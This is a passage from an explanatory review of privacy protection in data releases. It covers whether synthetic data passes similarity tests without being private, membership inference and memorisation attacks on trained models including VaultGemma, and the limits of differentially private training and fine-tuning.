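Clifton and Tassa conclude that k-anonymity suits publishing files and differential privacy suits answering questions about data that stay unpublished. This division is reasonable in terms of accuracy, but the owner of a published file can't take it back if attackers turn out to know more than expected.

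## Is synthetic data private if it only passes tests?

A data holder can publish synthetic records, which belong to no real person, instead of altered real ones. Many companies sell software for this and treat the resulting file as anonymous if it isn't too similar to the original.

But synthetic records come from a model that learned from real people's data, and some of what it learned may come from a single person. IndHist, one of the simplest generators, counts how often each value occurs in each column, then fills each synthetic column separately by drawing values at those frequencies. Suppose only one of the 1,000 people in the original data was born in the Netherlands. Each synthetic row has a 0.1% chance of listing the Netherlands, so a file of 1,000 rows has a 63% chance of including it at least once. Although the rest of that row is made up, it still reveals that someone born in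 the Netherlands was in the original data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data Generation* (Menicucci, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) describes rare values, especially those that occur only once, as the main source of privacy risk.

Other generators also learn how columns are related. BayNet does this with a network of conditional frequencies, such as how common each occupation is at each level of education. CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce records and the other to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into records step by step. All of them can learn unusual combinations of values, which may belong to one person.

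### The usual tests

Three tests are common. Each uses a holdout set, which consists of real records that the model never saw.

- The exact-match test counts synthetic records that are identical to a training record. The file passes if they are no more common than in the holdout set.
- The distance to closest record (DCR) is how far a synthetic record is from the most similar training record. The file passes if the 5th percentile of these distances is at least as large as for the holdout set.
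- The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides that distance by the distance to the second most similar training record. The comparison is otherwise the same, and the ratio is meant to protect outliers.

The reasoning is that a stranger's record may resemble a training record by chance, so a synthetic record that is no closer to the training data than a stranger's seems harmless. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) uses a variant in which a good result is about half of the synthetic records being closer to a training record than to a holdout record.

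In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed twelve companies that sell synthetic data. All of them used at least one of these tests or a related filter, and five didn't offer differential privacy. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws.

Data can easily pass the tests without being private. The 5th percentile doesn't reflect how close the closest 5% of records are, so almost 50 records in a file of 1,000 could be slightly altered copies of real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro also point out that an exact copy of the holdout set passes all three tests, although publishing it would expose half of the holder's real records. The distance test can also overstate the risk. According to *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), this happens when many real people have similar records, because a synthetic record can then be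 close to all of them without depending on any one.

### A file that passes and exposes someone

The example of the person from the Netherlands comes from a real experiment. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) trained CTGAN on records from Adult, a common benchmark made from a public sample of 1994 US census data. Only one of its 48,842 records gives "Holland-Netherlands" as the native country. That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic files when the record was in the training data and in none when it wasn't. Anyone who finds the value in a file can therefore be certain that this person was in the training data.

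All of these files passed all three tests. The distance between two records is the sum of their differences across all 15 columns, so a matching country has little effect on it. The synthetic rows that listed the Netherlands weren't the ones closest to the real person's record. A holder could add a test for unique values, but it would miss unique combinations.

Differential privacy rules this out. If an outcome is impossible without a person's record, (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows it with probability at most δ when the record is included. CTGAN would need a δ of at least 0.92, although even a δ of one in a million can be too high.

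### Attacks on synthetic files

*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) had already shown that outliers are at risk. In its experiments, the attacker knows the target's record and the type of generator, and has 10,000 other records from the same population. The attacker trains many generators, some with the target's record and some without, and then trains a classifier to tell which files came from generators trained with the record. The attacker then applies the classifier to the published file to guess whether the target's record was in the training data.

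Stadler and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset and on Texas hospital records, using 1,000 records at a time. For randomly chosen people, the attacker did little better than guessing. For four of the five outliers in the Texas data, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time with each of three generators. For one of these four, the attacker was right more than 99% of the time when the generator was CTGAN.

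Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data*, object that the test files made without the target contained no similar outliers, so any trace of an outlier gave the target away. When they included other outliers, the attack became much less successful. The criticism is fair, since a patient with an unusually expensive hospital stay is safer if other patients had similar stays. But someone whose record resembles nobody else's doesn't have this protection.

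Yao and colleagues attacked many more records, choosing 100 outliers for each of nine combinations of dataset and generator. They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a file made with the target's record than to one made without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In seven of the nine combinations, every file passed the tests, yet in most combinations the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for many of the outliers. When BayNet was trained on UK census records, 12% of the files failed, but excluding them made the attack no less successful.

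The risk wasn't limited to outliers. Yao and colleagues ran their attack on all 1,000 people in the Adult data used to train BayNet. It scored at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, even though every synthetic file passed the tests. A larger training set would probably reduce each person's influence, so these figures may overstate the risk in a big release.

Diffusion models leaked too. In most cases, an attacker who had only generated data could identify more than 5% of the training records without wrongly flagging any of 200 records from outside the training set. A file's average distance from the real data did not reliably indicate how safe it was. The correlation between average distance and the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where a positive value means that files further from the real data tended to leak more. Each correlation was based on only ten files.

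### When the test itself leaks

Some companies let customers generate as many synthetic files as they like, edit them and see their privacy test scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that an attacker can use the scores to check whether someone was in the training data. The attacker runs the exact-match test on a synthetic file, adds the target's record and runs the test again. If the score changes, the target was in the training data. The attack takes two queries and always worked in their experiments.

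The idea also extends to people the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker looks for synthetic records that are close to a real one, then changes them one column at a time until the distance score reaches zero. This recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, depending on the dataset and generator. On a dataset of handwritten digits, sampling from the generator recovered no outliers, while adjusting records using the scores recovered at least 80%, so most of the information came from the scores, not the generator. Training the generator with differential privacy didn't prevent the attack, because the scores were still computed directly from the real data.

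A holder who publishes one file and keeps the scores secret is not vulnerable to this. But deleting synthetic records that are too close to real ones can also leak information. In a simple two-column example, Ganev and De Cristofaro generated so many records that the deletions left visible holes around the real outliers.

### What an unsuccessful attack proves

Attacks can prove that a generator leaks, but they can't prove that it is private, because another attack may succeed where one failed. Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three established membership attacks against CTGAN on the same outlier, and the attacks scored 0.56, 0.65 and 0.80. A data holder who tried only the weakest attack might have concluded that this person was fairly safe.

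Yao and colleagues want data holders to replace distance tests with membership attacks, particularly when they claim that a file is legally anonymous. This would be a clear improvement, but someone could still develop a better attack after the file is published.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, conclude that similarity tests are unlikely to meet the standard for anonymous data in European data protection law, while differential privacy can if properly applied. Ganev works at SAS, which owns a company that sells synthetic data software with differential privacy. The paper's conclusion about the tests seems right, but its conclusion about differential privacy depends heavily on ε, which they say tends to be between 1 and 20 in practice. Near the top of that range, the guarantee alone is very weak.

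### Building synthetic data from noisy tables

A holder can train CTGAN or a diffusion model with DP-SGD, but a simpler approach usually works better for tabular data. The holder adds noise to a few tables of counts, fits a model to them, and publishes only records drawn from that model. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly by Google researchers, that such methods still dominate the field.

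*Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) describes the method that won a US government competition in 2018. The data were 1940 census records with 98 columns, which allow about 5 × 10²⁰⁵ different records. A table with a cell for each possible record would be almost entirely noise, so the method counts records using only a few columns at a time.

A short demonstration uses two tables, one of sex by employment status and one of employment status by school attendance. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 to every count. Together, the two noisy tables have an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

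A program called Private-PGM then finds a distribution that fits both noisy tables. Suppose they show 300,000 people in the labour force, of whom 75% are men and 2% attend school. The tables don't show whether men and women in the labour force attend school at different rates, so the program uses 2% for both and estimates that 4,500 of the men attend. The holder can draw any number of synthetic records from this distribution with no further privacy loss.

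Someone still has to choose the tables. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, automate this choice:

1. Start with a rough model of the data.
2. Score each candidate table. A table scores highly if the current model predicts it badly, if a noisy measurement would improve the model, and if planned analyses need it.
3. Choose a table at random with the exponential mechanism, which favours high scores.
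4. Add Gaussian noise to every count in that table.
5. Fit the model to all the noisy tables so far, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
6. Draw synthetic records from the final model.

The choice in step 3 has to be random because the best choice of tables can itself reveal private information, as *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) notes. Each round therefore uses some of the budget to choose a table and some to measure it. AIM sets the number of rounds automatically, according to *PRISMA* (2026), and skips tables that would make the model too large to compute.

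Synthetic data needs a guarantee of differential privacy itself. Individual differential privacy (iDP), a version tied to the actual dataset, is not enough, because Protivash and colleagues reconstructed a whole dataset from answers that satisfied it. Menicucci and colleagues prove only an approximate form of iDP, and only for some settings of their generator.

### Accuracy for common and rare groups

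In the experiments by McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than the next best method's. But the noise affects small groups much more than large ones. The table shows this for a simpler predecessor of AIM that measures ten tables and splits its budget equally between choosing and measuring them, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| ε | Standard deviation of noise in each count | Typical error for a group of 5,000 | Typical error for a group of 50 |
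|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 235 | 5% | 470% |
| 1 | 24 | 0.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.05% | 5% |

These figures cover only groups that have their own cell in one of the tables. For any other group, accuracy also depends on whether the model's assumptions are right.

Recent results for ordinary prediction tasks are good. In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) publishes noisy counts chosen to help train classifiers and generates records from them. At ε = 2, classifiers trained on the synthetic version of Adult came within 0.02 AUC of those trained on an equally large sample of real records. On a health survey and a bank's marketing data, the average gap was at most 0.04. At this ε, an attacker can flag members at a rate at most 76 percentage points higher than non-members. The strongest attack Nnona tried stayed far below that limit.

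A good average score is weak evidence of accuracy for minorities, however. Nnona's method leaves out any group whose noisy size falls below a minimum, so the smallest groups may disappear from the counts. Nnona also cites evidence that methods based on small tables miss patterns involving many columns, which standard benchmarks don't measure. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) acknowledge that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for outliers and underrepresented groups, whereas similarity tests needn't reduce it for anyone. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a file can't reliably show that its only Dutch-born person exists while also hiding that fact.

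### The same hospital records, with and without noise

Stadler and colleagues compared BayNet with PrivBayes, a differentially private version of the same generator. They also masked the Texas records with a procedure that was based on one from England's health service and included k-anonymity with k = 10. Masking left three of the five outliers exposed, with at least one attack right at least 85% of the time for each. With BayNet, the same kind of attack was right at most 76% of the time for these three. For one outlier, PrivBayes lowered the attack's accuracy to about 62% at ε = 10 and 52% at ε = 1.

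They then trained classifiers to predict which of five levels of mortality risk a patient had.

| Training data | Accuracy with 1,000 records | Accuracy with 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

The differentially private generator scored six percentage points lower than BayNet with 1,000 records, but only half a point lower with 5,000. Masking scored 70.5% on the smaller dataset, higher than either generator.

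Simple averages were much worse. One type of hospital charge averaged about 10,000 in the original data and over 200,000 in BayNet's version. The generators needed to know the range of possible charges, and Stadler and colleagues had used a range from other patients' records that was far too wide. Differential privacy can't have caused the error, because BayNet adds no noise for privacy. Taking the range from the original data reduced BayNet's error from 215,000 to 9,000, but made outliers easy to detect again.

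Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than traditional masking. Sarmin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on the same Texas dataset, using different attacks and several values of k. The answer seems to depend on the generator, the attack and how the holder sets the ranges.

### Errors in the software

The published software for PrivBayes and for PATE-GAN, another differentially private generator, read those ranges and the lists of possible categories from the data, which broke the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, an attacker should have been right at most about 55% of the time, but was right over 95% of the time for two of the five Texas outliers. After Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of the outliers were protected to the level the guarantee requires.

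Sarmin and colleagues instead blame the design of the experiment, in which the datasets with and without the target came from different distributions. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs where an outlier replaces an ordinary person. Publishing a range taken directly from the data breaks the guarantee even if no one attacks the release.

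Nnona acknowledges that some of the 2026 experiments took the shortcut of drawing their lists of categories from the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro's 2026 paper cites subtle bugs even in well-scrutinised privacy libraries. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend that data holders test synthetic data for leaks before using or sharing it, even if the method has been proved private. An attack that does better than the proof allows shows that the software is faulty.

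### Israel's birth records

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of births in 2014, generated from a PrivBayes model of the national registry. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who helped to design the release, calculated a total ε of 9.98. Before publishing the file, the ministry checked it against the real records using a set of acceptance criteria. It disclosed the results only approximately, and counted both the checks and the choice of model towards the total ε. The guarantee therefore covers the results of the checks, which was not true of the scores that Ganev and De Cristofaro exploited.

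But an ε of 9.98 is large. It would allow an attacker who starts at even odds about some fact in a birth record to become 99.995% certain of it. The real risk is probably much lower, but the proof doesn't show by how much.

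## Do trained models need differential privacy?

Releasing a model can expose the records it was trained on, even if the developer never publishes real or synthetic records. Attackers can exploit such a model in two main ways.

The first is membership inference, in which an attacker typically checks whether the model's error on Alice's record is unusually low. But some examples are easier to predict than others, so an attack that uses the same threshold for every record can't reliably tell an easy example the model never saw from a hard one it was trained on (*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, 2025).

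The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, sets a separate standard for each example:

1. Train many "shadow" models on similar data, some with Alice's record and some without.
2. Measure each shadow model's error on her record.
3. Fit one bell curve to the errors of the models that saw it and another to the errors of those that didn't.
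4. Measure the real model's error and calculate which curve makes it more likely.

The second way is to get a model to reproduce its training data. In a common test, a researcher gives a language model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Such memorisation can expose a phone number or a paragraph of a private email to someone who didn't already have it, whereas membership inference starts with a record the attacker already knows.

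### Why averages mislead

Early studies reported how often a membership attack was correct overall. Suppose an attacker examines 10,000 people who were in the training data and 10,000 who weren't. One attack flags 6,000 members and 4,000 non-members. Another flags 500 members and 10 non-members. The first classifies about 60% of people correctly and the second about 52%, yet the second is far more dangerous because 98% of the people it flags were in the data, compared with 60% for the first.

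Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that an attack catches) at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. By this measure most earlier attacks did badly, and LiRA was ten times as powerful. The false-positive rate has to be very low because members may be rare among the people an attacker is interested in. If only one candidate in 100 was in the training data, even the second attack would be wrong for two thirds of the people it flagged.

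But this measure still averages over people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person was in the training data. That person is completely exposed, but an attack on the whole dataset would identify at most one member, so its measured success rate would fall as the dataset grew.

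Real models show a milder version of this. Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on about 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members on average, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the most exposed image. The images at greatest risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land or a picture of people labelled "truck".

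### Can ordinary training methods do the job?

Membership inference works best on models that overfit, meaning they do much better on their training examples than on new ones. Developers can already reduce overfitting with methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off connections in a neural network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. These methods usually make models more accurate.

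*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods with DP-SGD. Domingo-Ferrer is a co-author, so the paper comes from the same group of critics as the *Communications of the ACM* piece. The researchers trained networks on Adult, MNIST and CIFAR-10, then ran a standard set of membership attacks. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members flagged as members minus the share of non-members flagged as members, and reported the highest value for any attack on any of several subsets of the data. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

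| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Attacker's advantage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 64 points | 88 seconds |
| 25% dropout and L2 regularisation | 71.8% | 10 points | 97 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 37.8% | 10 points | 3,830 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 9 points | 3,819 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 483 | 49.9% | 10 points | 4,255 seconds |

The ordinary methods appear to protect people as well as DP-SGD does, while producing more accurate models and adding almost nothing to the training time. On MNIST, 50% dropout and DP-SGD at ε = 8 both left an attacker with an advantage of 19 points, but the model trained with dropout was 98.4% accurate, compared with 91.7% for DP-SGD. The differences were smaller on Adult.

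Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also found DP-SGD awkward to use. They aimed for ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and trained each model until it stopped improving. The noise required depends on the number of passes through the data, but the noise also changes how many passes the model needs. They needed six attempts to hit the target, and the final model classified only 12% of images correctly across ten classes. Each attempt used the private data to set up the next one, and the final ε does not include the resulting privacy loss.

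They conclude that DP-SGD with a large ε is just adding noise under a more impressive name. Developers who use it do have to test how well it protects people, but for three reasons the experiment is weak evidence that dropout protects them equally well.

Some training images can be severely exposed even when an attacker's advantage is 10 points. An attacker who could identify 5,000 of 50,000 training images with certainty, but learned nothing about the rest, would have an advantage of exactly 10 points.

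The measurements also seem too noisy to compare small amounts of leakage. On MNIST at ε ≈ 0.11, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues measured an advantage of 20 points, although the limit they quote, e^ε − 1, allows at most 12 points. Either the software failed to provide its guarantee or, more likely, the measured advantage was inflated by chance because it was the highest of many results. Chance differences would also explain why the advantage on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 10 points while ε rose from 1 to 483.

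Finally, their DP-SGD models were poor. They reached 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, while another team in their literature survey reached 66% at ε ≈ 7.5. The weaker models were trained in batches of 100 images, and DP-SGD generally needs far larger batches to keep the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients.

### Attacking the most exposed examples

Aerni and colleagues tried to avoid these problems when they tested five other heuristic defences on CIFAR-10. They tuned each defence to give as much privacy as possible while keeping accuracy on new images at 88% or higher. For each defence, they trained 64 models and planted each of 500 canaries in half of them. They chose canaries that resembled the examples the defence protects worst, and adapted the attack to the defence where they could.

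They also treated DP-SGD as a heuristic defence. They raised ε until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences, since those offer no provable guarantees, and used recent improvements to the training method. The table shows the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, first by ordinary LiRA on random images and then by the adapted attacks on canaries.

| Defence | Accuracy | Random images caught | Canaries caught |
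|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP (obscures how confident the model is) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the model fitting its examples too closely) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| MoCo (learns mostly from unlabelled images) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| SELENA (learns from models that never saw the example) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
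| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Each heuristic failed for a different reason. HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores but keeps its top answer, so the attackers gave the model 18 slightly altered copies of an image and recorded which copies it classified correctly. A model is more likely to classify these copies correctly if it was trained on the original.

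SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. For each example, the final model learns only from the models that weren't trained on it. This works if no two examples are alike, but it can fail when the data contain near-duplicates. Suppose two nearly identical photos show a bird, and one is labelled "airplane". Some of the models used for the correctly labelled photo will have been trained on the mislabelled one, so the wrong label still reaches the final model. CIFAR-10 contains such pairs. When each canary's near-duplicate was always in the training data and had the same wrong label, the attack caught 99.7% of the canaries.

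DFKD shows that a method can look more private than it is. Its final model is trained only on synthetic images, and it appeared safer than every other heuristic in the table when attacks targeted random images, but it was the second worst when they targeted canaries.

DP-SGD did much better at similar accuracy, even with an ε above 3,000, which guarantees practically nothing. This is probably because it clips every example's gradient. Clipping has the most effect on mislabelled and unusual examples, which tend to pull hardest on a model. Aerni and colleagues add that DP-SGD needed about as much computation as the least demanding heuristics they tested, which is very different from training for 40 times as long.

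But DP-SGD lost its advantage when its accuracy was raised towards 92%. SELENA was then more accurate and leaked less, though neither method was safe. Some memorisation may be unavoidable at that accuracy, because a model can only classify rare kinds of image correctly if it memorises the few examples it has seen.

Aerni and colleagues didn't test dropout, so they didn't directly refute Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. But their unprotected model already used mild L2 regularisation, and the attack still identified every canary. RelaxLoss, which also works by limiting overfitting, had the worst result of any defence. Dropout therefore seems unlikely to protect the most exposed people, even if it protects most others well. The two papers disagree mainly because Blanco-Justicia and colleagues measured leakage across the whole dataset, with a badly tuned version of DP-SGD, while Aerni and colleagues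 looked for the worst cases.

Later work supports looking for the worst cases. In the 2026 audit of a Google language model fine-tuned on Enron emails, older kinds of canary missed leakage that better ones revealed. Attacks also keep improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports catching over 25% more members than strong existing attacks at low false-positive rates. All the figures in the table, including those for DP-SGD, are therefore minimums. They also come from one dataset of small images, so the ranking could differ on other data.

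### Membership attacks on language models

Large language models seem to be harder targets for membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that developers train them on more data and repeat it fewer times, so each example affects the model less. Some recent attacks therefore combine evidence from many examples to infer whether a whole dataset was used.

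Several studies had nevertheless reported high success, with an AUC of around 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. Many of these compared text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer topics. In fairer tests, the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing. These attacks needed little computation and trained no shadow models, so it was unclear whether they did poorly because they were weak or because the models leaked little about their training data.

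Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, settled this for models of up to a billion parameters by running the strong attack, LiRA, despite the computation it requires. They trained over 4,000 models on web text and used 128 shadow models per target. When the models saw each example once, the attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was 0.59 for a model with 10 million parameters, just under 0.70 at 85 million, and 0.55 at both 489 million and a billion.

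This is reassuring about the typical web page, but AUC is an average, so Aerni and colleagues' objection applies to it. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on an example and how easily they could extract its text. A developer therefore can't conclude from a low AUC that a model won't output someone's email.

### Duplicates, personal details and filters

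Language model developers mostly rely on measures that take fewer resources than differential privacy. They remove repeated text from the training data, delete personal details, and block outputs that copy the training data.

Removing duplicates probably helps. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.62 for the first and 0.74 for the second. Repetition seems to have a much larger effect on memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, cite earlier findings that models almost never memorise text that occurs only once. They tested Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 14,500 passages that each occurred at least five times in a public collection of text, and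 it completed 10.9% of them exactly.

But removing duplicates can't stop membership inference altogether, since models trained on each example only once still leaked a little. It also misses facts that are repeated in different words. Fifty web pages could mention Alice's illness without any two being copies.

Deleting personal details from text has the same weakness as deleting names from a table. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found simple anonymisation insufficient for text. Google filters "certain personal information" out of the training data for its Gemma models, but every Gemma model trained without differential privacy still reproduced a detectable amount of its training data. The rate fell with each generation as Google changed its methods.

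Filters on a model's output catch exact copies more easily than near-copies. In Diwan and colleagues' test, Gemma 2 produced text within a 10% edit of the original passage 17.1% of the time, and a filter that blocked only exact matches would have missed over a third of those cases. A filter is also useless once people can download the model, because they can run it without the filter. These measures take little effort and are worth using, but none of them limits what an attacker could learn about a particular person.

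### VaultGemma

Google tested differentially private training in September 2025 with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is strict for machine learning.

This required an unusual training setup. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of text, so that the noise was small compared with their combined gradient, and training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that developers using differential privacy should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they otherwise would.

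The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
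| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to *vaultgemma 1b*, Google's download page for the model, VaultGemma scored 26.5% on a harder set of science questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Google describes the model as comparable to non-private ones from about five years earlier, which is roughly right but slightly generous, since GPT-2 was six years old and did clearly better on HellaSwag. Privacy does not account for all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data and design of Gemma 2.

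In Google's own test on about a million training passages, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately. This is expected for text that occurs once, because under the guarantee the chance of producing 50 specific tokens stays tiny even at ε = 2. But for a yes-or-no fact, the same ε can let an attacker's confidence rise from 50% to 88%. Sinha and McKenna's summary that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence therefore overstates what the proof establishes.

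### What counts as one record?

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not a whole document or a person. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Its sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. By the general rule for groups, text with seven copies is protected only at ε = 14, a value that one of differential privacy's inventors has reportedly called pointless. A 7,500-word diary would span about ten sequences, which gives ε = 20 even if it occurs only once.

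Diwan and colleagues tested VaultGemma on repeated passages, which the guarantee barely covers. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. In one case it received the first half of a long random-looking code and produced the second half, which can't have been a lucky guess.

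None of this violates the guarantee, but it shows that "trained with differential privacy" means little unless the unit of protection is stated. Much of the text may have been harmless, since people usually copy things that are already public. But private text can also have many copies, for instance when everyone in an email thread quotes the first message. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers know which text belongs to whom, but developers usually don't know this for text from the web.

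Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma to complete sentences such as "Email address of Mark is". In 2 of 200 attempts, the answer matched a real person's details. They caution that this doesn't prove memorisation, because they couldn't check the training data.

Nobody seems to have since released a larger language model pretrained with differential privacy. Later research has mostly applied differential privacy to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

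### More invented facts

Ramesh and colleagues found that differential privacy makes models generate more falsehoods, in addition to the loss of rare facts that might be expected. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles created after its original training data were collected, plus 20,000 others. They prompted it to write articles on the same topics, then used software to split the results into separate claims and check each one against the real article.

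| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Even at ε = 16, the model lost most of what fine-tuning had taught it about AI topics. At ε = 8, it did no better than before fine-tuning. The automatic checks were imperfect, but human readers found the same pattern. Among the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims when the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy and 32% at ε = 16.

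Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible next words and so makes wrong ones more likely. The private models often scored better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so studies that report only perplexity may understate the harm. But fine-tuning with noise did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had already learned, which suggests that most of the harm is confined to the new material.

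### Is a model private if it learned from the web first?

A hospital that wants a language model for its notes will probably start with an existing model. It can use one trained on public data without privacy protection, and apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on the notes. Because the model has already learned the language, it has less to learn from the noisy gradients.

Pretraining a model on public data before fine-tuning it with differential privacy can make it much more accurate. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of images, using CIFAR-10 as the private data. At ε = 1, it classified 79% of new images correctly, compared with 38% for the network they trained from scratch. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses for several language models fine-tuned in this way, and *Protecting Private Code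 in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a model that completes programmers' code. The choice of public data also matters. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), choosing the mixture to suit a private collection of mathematical text, instead of using 16 sources equally, cut perplexity by about 13% at ε = 1.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling such models private. People didn't necessarily agree to make public the web text about them, which can include leaked files or posts meant for a small audience. A model may reproduce that text no matter how carefully the hospital handles its own notes. They warn that advertising these models as "private" could cause harm and erode trust in differential privacy.

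The VaultGemma report makes the same argument for pretraining with differential privacy. Fine-tuning can't erase what a model has already memorised, and the danger of exposing it is greatest if anyone can download the model and probe it. Someone who needs a privacy guarantee for the people in the pretraining data currently has to accept a model about as capable as GPT-2.

But the objection is mainly to the label. If the hospital's patients appear only in its notes, DP-SGD at a small ε protects them just as well whatever data the model was trained on beforehand. An accurate label would specify that the guarantee covers only the notes, and whether it applies to each note or to each patient.

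Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also doubt that the accuracy gains carry over to sensitive data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of ordinary objects, while medical notes may not resemble much on the public web. Ramesh and colleagues' results fit this concern, although the differences are small. At ε = 8, fine-tuning helped slightly on science topics, which other articles in GPT-J's training data had probably covered, but it didn't help on AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained.

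Their last objection is that pretraining helps most with the largest models, which few organisations can run themselves. A hospital might then have to send its patients' notes to an outside company, and DP-SGD doesn't protect the notes from that company. This matters less for models small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, but those models also gain the least from pretraining.

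## What happened when the US census changed methods?

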